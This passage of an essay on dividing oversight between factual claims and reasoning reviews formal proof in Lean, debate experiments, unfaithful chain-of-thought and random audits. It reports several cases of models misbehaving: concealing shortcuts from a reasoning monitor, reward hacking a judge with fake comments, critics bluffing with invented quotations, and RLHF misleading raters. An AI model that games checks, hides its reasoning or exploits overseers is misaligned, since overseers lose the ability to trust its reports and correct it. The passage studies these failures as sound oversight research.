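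In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Checking only the reasoning in those two would have missed the problem, because they took the faulty construction from the first. Around 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

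Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check whether that statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena, a blog about Lean, gives an example of short code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code leaves out "positive", and Lean's natural numbers include zero. The formal statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

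That mistake would be caught, because Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the advertised theorem is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Xena reports that of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the full conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might wrongly assume that it did.

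How much people still have to read depends on the theorem. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem's statement takes only a few and uses definitions that experts have already checked. The classification of finite simple groups, which the AI company Axiom has also proved in Lean, is much harder to state because the definitions it needs take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. People have to check these definitions because Lean can't, though this is far less work than reading the proof.

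Someone also has to run the code, and the checker has to be sound. Lean (2026) released a fix in July for a bug that could have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted.

### When no program can check the step

Formal proof can't help much with the camera memo. The doubtful part is how many crashes the town would have had without the cameras, and Lean can't establish that number. It could only confirm that 12 is 25% of 48, and that the cameras prevented 12 crashes if the town would otherwise have had 48.

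Most scientific conclusions are in the same position. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank the checks for AI research. Formal proof is at the top, followed by running code against tests and then physical experiments, with human judgment and then a model's own opinion near the bottom. One of their examples is ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work.

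An overseer may also lack the material needed to check an inference. Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method improved accuracy by 3 points. The conclusion assumes that the agent didn't run the experiment 50 times and report only the best result. Even an overseer who reasons well can test that assumption only with a record of all the runs. Ding and colleagues examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

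### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on how the model came up with it. If Lean accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the model found it by insight or by trying a million combinations. But an overseer may also want to know why a model gave an answer, for instance to predict what it will do next, and the written reasoning may not show that.

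Anthropic's Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models' reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the options. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but not the hint that had changed it.

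More recently, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Mayne and colleagues, found that models' explanations of their answers help predict how the models will behave on other questions. But Zhu and colleagues point out that this self-knowledge doesn't give readers justifications they can verify. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), Ananthula and Kumarappan trained models to write explanations that conveyed a checker's verdict, such as whether Lean had accepted a proof. The explanations could do so accurately without reflecting how the model had reached its answer.

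This matters less when the written argument is more conclusive. An official can check the 25% in the camera memo by redoing the arithmetic, without knowing where the figure came from. But the causal conclusion rests on considerations the model selected, and the official sees only those. If the request had begun, "We are very proud of our new cameras," the model might have left out the earlier years because of that remark, and every sentence in the memo could still be true.

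A simple experiment might reveal this, though reading the memo more closely wouldn't. The official could send the same police records in three separate requests, one praising the cameras, one criticizing them and one doing neither. If the conclusion changes with the wording, something other than the crash counts is influencing it, whatever reasons the model gives.

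## Debates in which quotations are verified and arguments are judged

An official who suspects that the camera memo's causal argument is weak, but can't find the flaw, could ask a second model to argue that the cameras did nothing. Debate, an oversight method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, works roughly this way. Two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. Each model tries to win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The method depends on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

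Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge for one answer. They assign the model the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right 50% of the time.

In several of these experiments, a program confirms that quotations come from a text, while the judge, who can't read the text, decides what they prove. These experiments come closest to testing the approach of checking factual claims lightly and inferences closely.

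### A debate about a story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories, typically around 5,000 words long. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. A debate went like this:

1. Two copies of the same model receive the story, the question and the answer each must defend. The judge receives only the question and the two answers.
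2. Both debaters write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time, and put tags around any quotation from the story.
3. A program strips punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and the story, then looks for an exact match. It labels the quotation verified if it finds one and unverified if it doesn't. It doesn't check quotations that lack tags.
4. In two more rounds, the debaters read the earlier arguments and respond to them.
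5. The judge, who has instructions to trust only verified quotations, reads everything and states how likely each answer is to be right.

The labels did not always work on model judges, which sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instructions.

### What a matching quotation proves

A match proves little more than that the quoted words appear in the story. If a character says, "I never said I stole the money," a debater could quote "I stole the money" and the program would verify it. The program ignores punctuation, so it would also treat "You killed him?" and "You killed him." as identical. Even a complete quotation may come from a character who is lying or mistaken.

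Honest quotations can leave the question just as open. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, gives an example about an alien ship carrying human captives. The correct answer was that the ship mainly wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer named bounty hunters as the recipients instead. Both sides quoted the same passage, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. One side inferred that masters who wanted undamaged captives were probably bounty hunters.

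The other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This point was decisive, but no quotation can prove that something is absent from a text. A judge who can't read the story can only notice that the first side didn't quote a line about bounty hunters, though it had every reason to.

The dispute in *Anderson* over the "new bride" remark was similar. Both courts had the same words in the transcript but disagreed about what they showed.

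Debate partly makes up for the weakness of the program's check, because the opponent has the same text and can quote the omitted words "I never said." In consultancy, the judge has to guess that something is missing and ask for it.

### Short debates that did not help

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 people 90 seconds with a story. Some also saw excerpts that writers had picked to support each answer, and others saw those excerpts with a short argument for each answer. On about half of the questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions, so excerpts improved accuracy but adding arguments did not improve it further.

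The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other, so in the two-turn experiment they added counterarguments and allowed more time. People who saw only the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and counterarguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Judges who could not read the story

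Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge entirely and got a better result. Their debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlighted. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

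Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were not significantly more accurate in debates than in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story, often repeated itself, and was bad at defending wrong answers.

Khan and colleagues then got debate to work with models. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one a model judge rated most persuasive.

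| Who argued and who judged | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued and judged (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

These models are now long out of date, so the percentages are of only historical interest. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more useful, particularly because model judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

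Michael and colleagues also measured whether the effort was worthwhile by scoring each judge as log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally assigned to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who declared the answers equally likely and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. The average judge would therefore have scored higher by stopping at once than by questioning a human consultant, which the researchers attributed to the penalty for extra rounds.

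### Debaters with nothing hidden to quote

Debaters have an obvious advantage over the judge when only they can read the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters can. They used nine sets of questions, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing and four models judging. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same material as the debaters.

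Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of question. When the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge, debate also made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was answering alone. When there was no hidden article, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself. Khan and colleagues had likewise found that debate didn't help when judges had the same information as the debaters.

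Judges did best when they read the article themselves. An overseer who has access to the police records should therefore read them rather than rely on quotations from two models.

Consultancy is also easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues counted only cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, it was right 88% of the time on questions with a hidden article. In those cases, judges did better overall with consultancy than with debate, because they mostly agreed with a consultant that was mostly right. Debate made them much better at rejecting the model's wrong choices, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. Which method is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

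### People with mistaken beliefs

Unlike the judges in the story experiments, people checking AI answers about the real world often have opinions beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and gave the arguing models reference sources to cite. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, people who had started with the right one kept it only 49% of the time.

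*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) studied debates without the private text, so there were no quotations for a program to match. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

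The study had 507 human participants across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, percentages consistent with a group of 92 people. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The rise is statistically significant, but 92 people guessing at random would match or beat the final accuracy about 9% of the time. The debate group also started below 50%, so a debate that only made people doubt their first answers would have raised their accuracy. Better evidence comes from another group, who read a debate before discussing it with other people. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading and did not improve further after the discussion. The gain from reading was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

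Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed some models to hold false beliefs, debate helped a few of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro the most.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The commercial models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had less to learn from debate than people did. Their suggestion would also explain a result they cite from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), that debate without hidden information helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

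The human participants may have gained for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.5 had no private document, but it almost certainly knew far more about supersonic aircraft than they did. A participant who had never heard of Concorde would learn a decisive fact from a debater who described its passenger flights. So the study shows that debate can help people when the debater has no private document, but it doesn't show that debate would still help if the debater knew nothing the participants didn't.

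### Better facts or better arguments

Most of the direct evidence suggests that judges gained more from the quotations than from the arguments. Khan and colleagues tried debates with quotations only, arguments only, and both. Model judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read. The early experiments with excerpts had similar results, as did Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, where one-turn debate did not significantly improve accuracy but search results with quotations did.

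Human judges seem to have worked this way too. Of the 16 who answered a survey for Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers also read the debates that human judges got wrong. They found that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them, and they blamed an invalid leap of logic by the judge in only 2%. But the questions had clear answers, so judges may have needed to do little difficult reasoning once they had seen the right passage.

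More quotations don't automatically help. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges saw 5.8% of the story in an average human consultancy and 3.5% in a debate, but they were less accurate in consultancy. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Whether someone has a reason to quote the passages that count against an answer seems to matter more than how much is quoted.

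In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested how much debaters' replies to each other add. They showed judges a case for each answer, written by consultants who never saw each other's work. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so much of the benefit came from seeing both sides. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant loss when they cut debates from three rounds to one, which leaves no room for replies.

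Replies may matter more in other conditions. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to win debates raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade brought no such gain, even when judges saw both sides. Later work found that models trained by debate can also learn to exploit the judge. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

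Facts and arguments are also hard to separate, because a good reply to a bad inference is often another fact, such as the earlier years' crash counts missing from the camera memo.

These results don't support checking facts lightly as a general rule. Matching words is a very light check, and in these experiments it worked alongside an opponent who had read the whole text and was looking for faults. An overseer who used the same word-matching program without an opponent would be running a consultancy. Khan and colleagues also limit their results to debates with verifiable evidence, because a debater who could invent quotations could make up a different story to fit the wrong answer.

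### An experiment that would separate the causes

The comparison between debate and consultancy can't show whether dividing the checking this way is a good idea, because the program verified quotations in both. Even the test of quotations against arguments is confounded, because the debaters worked under a different rule in each version and may have chosen different quotations as well.

A better experiment would fix the quotations first and then add one thing at a time, with different judges at each stage:

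| What the judge sees | What the change from the row above would measure |
|---|---|
| The question and two answers | Starting point |
| Verified quotations chosen by both debaters | The value of evidence |
| The same quotations, with an argument for each answer | The value of argument |
| The same material, with replies but no new quotations | The value of rebuttal |
| The whole story as well | The cost of keeping the text from the judge |

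The researchers could measure the value of verification by altering some of the quotations and showing the verification labels to only half of the judges. They would also need some questions that a single passage settles and others that require the judge to combine several passages. If arguments helped only with the second kind, overseers would have a reason to save their closest scrutiny of reasoning for answers that draw on several passages.

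The experiment would need about 900 independent judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. Michael and colleagues took most of a year to collect 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies.

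## How models and judges respond to uneven scrutiny

In most of the debate experiments, researchers changed what the judge saw while the debating models stayed the same. But people and models can adapt over time to how others check their work. If an overseer checks factual claims lightly and inferences closely, a false number is more likely to get through than a bad argument, so anyone who gains from approval does better with the false number.

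In the speed-camera memo, a writer who wanted to make useless cameras look successful could either inflate the first crash count or ignore regression to the mean.

### How errors move

Suppose a company trains a model to write such memos, and 100 memos in each round of training contain an error, either a false count or a bad inference. At first, 20 of the errors are false counts and 80 are bad inferences, so the raters concentrate on inferences. They catch 80% of the bad inferences but only 20% of the false counts. Training makes the model write more of what the raters approve, so assume that each round has the same mix of errors as the ones the raters missed in the previous round.

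| Round | False counts | Bad inferences | Errors caught with uneven checking | Errors caught if raters caught half of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 4 + 64 = 68 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 16 + 16 = 32 | 50 |

In the first round, 16 false counts and 16 bad inferences get through, so the second round has equal numbers of each. A company that tested uneven checking only in the first round would conclude that it was clearly better. By the third round, however, uneven checking catches fewer than half as many errors as it did in the first. If the raters caught half of each kind, the mix would stay the same.

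Real training also rewards memos without errors, so the total number of errors should fall. Many errors also can't switch from one kind to the other. A model that misremembers a date could not have made a bad inference instead. The example applies to errors that help an answer win approval, such as those that make a weak case look strong.

Training makes approved memos more common, so if raters tend to miss false counts, a model can shift toward them without a plan or any knowledge of the raters. Similarly, a spam filter that misses one kind of message leaves an inbox full of that kind. A dishonest official who knew the raters' habits would make the same switch deliberately and immediately.

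A strategic writer can shift errors to where scrutiny is lighter as soon as someone announces a new rule. A model that has finished training, and doesn't reason about who will check its work, will keep making the same errors however users check it. An official who skims the numbers in such a model's memos will miss some errors but won't cause more of them, unless the developer trains the model on the official's verdicts.

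### Sentencing judges and appeal courts

The best legal evidence on deliberate adaptation comes from American criminal sentencing. In *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines* (2005, published in a journal in 2007), Schanzenbach and Tiller tested whether trial judges take account of how closely appeal courts will review different parts of a sentence.

The Sentencing Guidelines date from 1987 and were meant to make federal sentences more consistent. They give a range of months for each combination of offense level and criminal history. During the period of the study, a judge could change a sentence in two main ways:

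- An adjustment moves the offense level up or down because of a finding of fact. For example, a finding that the defendant played a "minor" part in the crime takes off two levels, and a "minimal" part takes off four. Appeal courts reviewed these findings for clear error.
- A departure takes the sentence outside the range. The judge had to find unusual facts and also reach a legal conclusion, that the Guidelines did not adequately account for them. Appeal courts reviewed departures more closely.

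Schanzenbach and Tiller assumed that judges have political views about punishment and don't want an appeal court to reverse them. They predicted that judges would depart more often when the appeal court shared their politics. They expected adjustments to depend much less on the appeal court, because even an unsympathetic one would rarely overturn a finding of fact.

The study covered 365,062 sentences from 1992 to 2001. Judges made adjustments in 91% of cases, lowering the offense level in 53% and raising it in 38%. They departed from the guidelines on their own initiative in only about 11%, nearly always downward. The results largely fitted the predictions. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents generally gave shorter sentences for violent crime, theft and drug trafficking. Their use of departures depended on the politics of the appeal court, while both parties' appointees used adjustments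 to move sentences in the direction they preferred, regardless of that court's politics. The Society Pages also reports some evidence that Democratic appointees used adjustments to raise sentences for white-collar crime.

The main weakness is that Schanzenbach and Tiller's data identified only the district, not the sentencing judge, so they used the share of the district's judges each party had appointed. Their follow-up, *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines*, draws on a new data set about judges. Later research on federal human trafficking cases matched judges to defendants. It also found that departures depend on the appeal court, with judges 2.1 times as likely to depart downward when Democratic appointees held a majority there.

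The high rate of adjustments proves little by itself. Over 90% of the sentences followed plea bargains, and the Guidelines reduce the offense level for defendants who accept responsibility, so many adjustments were probably routine. The study also doesn't show that any finding was false, since two honest judges could disagree about whether a courier's part in a drug deal was minor or minimal. It is evidence that light review gives judges room to pursue their own preferences, but not for the stronger claim that judges hide errors where review is light.

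Later changes in the law suggest the same thing. In 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory, and further decisions reduced the scrutiny that appeal courts gave to sentences. *Free at Last?* cites research suggesting that differences between judges then grew. Schanzenbach (2015), in *Racial Disparities, Judge Characteristics, and Standards of Review in Sentencing*, found that Democratic appointees were more lenient than Republican ones when the Guidelines were less binding. But judges gained more freedom under the Guidelines at about the same time as review became lighter, so we can't attribute these differences to lighter review alone.

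### Training on human approval

For AI, the best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write computer programs, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question, with access to the passage, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

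The training barely improved the answers, but people approved more of them. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

The programs show how errors can move to cases that people don't check. In a pilot study, people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test a person wrote. Afterward, some wrong programs passed every test people tried and failed only on harder cases. In the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with both factual and inferential errors, including more convincing made-up statistics and subtler causal fallacies.

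These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than by doing the task well. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive, since they did not redo everything.

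The original study is therefore mainly of historical interest, as an example of what a badly flawed reward can teach a model. It provides little evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people, but Zhu and colleagues found that preference training made wrong answers harder to recognize, which suggests the worry has some basis.

### A penalty on written reasoning

More recently, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

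*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

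An overseer who only searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, such talk stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger runs. It also concerns whether a shortcut shows up in the reasoning or in the solution, not whether an error is factual or inferential, but the mechanism is the same as in the memo example.

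Cheating may be getting rarer. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Whenever such a rate falls, Google's experience is a reason to ask whether developers trained the models against the same check used to measure it.

### Training models to debate

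In 2026 two groups tested whether training models through debate would counter this problem, with different results.

Wells and colleagues trained a model to debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge, playing both the solver, which proposed a solution, and the critic, which attacked it. The solver became more accurate, but Carro and colleagues note that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The critic attacked good solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates the critic sometimes called a solution correct at first, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

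Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, got a better result with harder problems and more capable models. (RLAIF is training on ratings from an AI judge instead of people.) They first trained a Gemini model without a critic, rewarding it whenever a weaker, fixed Gemini judge accepted its solution. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and by 60% of the way through training almost all its solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

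The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic was rewarded more as the solver was rewarded less. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers directly rewarded correct final answers. The gain of about two points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters more because developers can't tell when to stop training a model on questions without known answers.

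Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think models trained by debate will normally learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But the limit also keeps the critic from fully explaining some subtle errors, which take more than 150 words.

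Their test with a deliberately weakened judge is especially relevant to factual claims. The judge could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to bluff, often by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Khan and colleagues used a program to check quotations in their story debates, but this test did not, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped the weakened judge considerably, but a program that matched quotations against the solution would have been an easier way to stop the invented ones.

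### Random audits

An overseer who wants to check factual claims lightly could examine a random sample of them thoroughly. The writer can't know which claims will be in the sample, so any false claim might be caught.

Auditing a small sample does little if the only consequence of getting caught is rejection. In the memo example, a false count gets through 80% of the time and a bad inference 20% of the time. If raters also audited one memo in ten and found every false count in those memos, 72% of false counts would still get through. Raters would have to audit three-quarters of the memos to bring that down to the 20% rate for bad inferences through auditing alone.

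A larger penalty makes a smaller sample sufficient. Let approval be worth 1 and ordinary rejection 0, and let an error found in an audit cost P. If a is the share of memos audited, a false count is no better for the writer than a bad inference when

0.8(1 − a) − aP = 0.2

For a = 0.1, P is 5.2, so the penalty for an audited error has to be about five times the value of approval. For a = 0.05, P is 11.2. Penalties this large could teach a model to leave out useful facts or hedge all of them, and applying them rarely would make training less stable. Such penalties are also unfair if the auditor is wrong.

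None of the experiments above tested random audits, so the case for them rests on arithmetic like this. Even without a penalty, audits would help measure whether errors are moving. If an audit of 400 claims found that 5% were false, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 7%. Auditing 400 sentences would take about 16 hours at the Google DeepMind raters' pace of about 25 sentences an hour.

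An audit has to be better than the ordinary check. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers may find them as convincing as the original raters did.

### Checks kept out of training

If training weakens a check, developers can leave it out of training and use it only to monitor the model. Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

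OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking in stronger models far better by reading their reasoning than by watching only their actions and outputs. Adding this monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved models when training was light. But with enough training pressure, the models learned to reason without revealing their intentions, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Developers therefore have to leave the monitor out of the reward to keep it informative, which means giving up a real short-term improvement.

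For factual claims, a developer could train on one set of raters' verdicts and use a separate audit against original records only for measurement. The developer could then find errors through the audit without directly teaching the model to evade the auditor. This separation is hard to maintain, because a developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best audit score is selecting for whatever the auditor scores well. Choosing among ten versions exerts much weaker pressure than training on millions of examples, but the pressure grows each time the developer repeats the process.

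### Changing the reviewer

A model can learn the weaknesses of a judge that never changes, as one did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Using several judges, or changing them during training, should make exploiting any one weakness less rewarding. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that diverse juries could reduce exploitation of judges.

Carro and colleagues' own experiments give limited support to this idea. When groups of people read a debate and combined their answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. Diversity may matter more than the number of judges. In AI panels without diversity, a judge that was alone in being right switched to the others' answer more often than a judge that was alone in being wrong, while in diverse panels this pattern reversed. But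 the researchers did not train any models against these panels, so they could not test whether a panel is harder to exploit.

Five judges cost about five times as much as one but add little if they make the same mistakes, as the four commercial models did on 26 of the proofs in *LeanPRM*. In the memo example, one extra rater who always opened the police records would catch more false counts than four extra raters who read the memo the same way as the first.

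## Four ways of dividing scrutiny, compared

A rater who opens the police records costs money that could instead pay for someone to examine the memo's causal argument. An overseer could choose between them by any of four rules:

- Reasoning first: accept factual claims unless they are clearly wrong, and work through the inferences again.
- Facts first: check factual claims closely, and accept inferences more readily.
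- Equal checking: give every statement the same scrutiny.
- Best value: check whatever prevents the most harm for the effort, whether it is a factual claim or an inference.

### Where each rule works best

Checking the reasoning first makes sense when a reliable process has already taken care of the facts. If software copies crash counts straight from the police database into a memo, a traffic engineer reviewing it would gain little by looking up the counts again, but might notice within a minute that the memo overlooks regression to the mean.

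Checking facts first is better when the records are easy to look up and the reviewer has no special skill at judging the argument. A clerk who checked every case cited in the *Mata* brief would have found the invented ones without having to judge the legal reasoning.

Equal checking suits an overseer who can't tell which statements are risky, and it gives a writer no lightly checked place to put an error. It may also work nearly as well as a more complex rule, as Ye, Lyu and Tao found for surveys in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026). In their setting, an AI model predicts how people will answer each question, and a company pays some people to answer so that it can correct the predictions. A company that knew how hard each question was to predict should collect human answers in proportion to √(wA/c), where w is the question's importance, A is the variation the AI's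 predictions leave unexplained, and c is the cost of one human answer. Because of the square root, a question with four times as much unexplained variation gets only twice as many answers, other things equal.

Ye and colleagues' method learns A as the answers come in. In a simulation, it matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human answers, but on a real survey of 68 questions it saved at most 4.5%. The benefit was larger when the researchers made importance, cost and difficulty vary together. The method was used to estimate averages, so the savings could be quite different when the aim is to catch individual errors.

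Equal checking works badly when time is short. Twenty minutes for thirteen statements is about 90 seconds each, which may be enough to look up a crash count but is hardly enough to judge a causal argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar point about long proofs. Splitting a fixed amount of effort among the steps leaves less for each, so it helps only if the steps are sufficiently easier to check than the whole proof.

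The overseer could instead check a few randomly chosen claims thoroughly. But *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) shows that the longer a document is, the less trust it deserves after passing such a check. Suppose a document is equally likely to be entirely correct or to contain exactly two false claims, and an overseer who never misjudges a claim checks five and finds nothing wrong. If the document has ten claims, the probability of missing both false ones is 5/10 × 4/9, or 2/9, so the chance that the document is correct is 1/(1 + 2/9), or about 82%. If it has 80 claims, the same five checks raise that chance only from 50% to 53%. To reach 80%, the overseer would have to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80.

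The argument for the best-value rule is that it leads to the same checks as each of the other rules in the conditions that suit that rule. But it is much harder to apply, because the overseer has to estimate the value of each check.

### When a check is worth its cost

Six numbers determine whether a check is worthwhile:

- p is the chance that the statement is wrong.
- d is the chance that the check catches and corrects the error, if there is one.
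- H is the harm that correcting the error avoids.
- c is the cost of the check.
- f is the chance of a false alarm, in which the check rejects a statement that was right.
- F is the harm a false alarm does.

Without a check, the expected loss is pH. With one, the overseer pays c, still suffers H if the check misses an error, and suffers F if it raises a false alarm. Checking is better when

pH > c + p(1 − d)H + (1 − p)fF

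Subtracting p(1 − d)H from both sides gives the rule:

pdH > c + (1 − p)fF

Suppose a crash count has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check would correct 90% of such errors, and a wrong count would waste $10,000. With no false alarms, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $180. If the check takes $2 of staff time, the official should do it. When there isn't time for every worthwhile check, the official should start with those that have the highest net benefit per dollar, [pdH − (1 − p)fF]/c.

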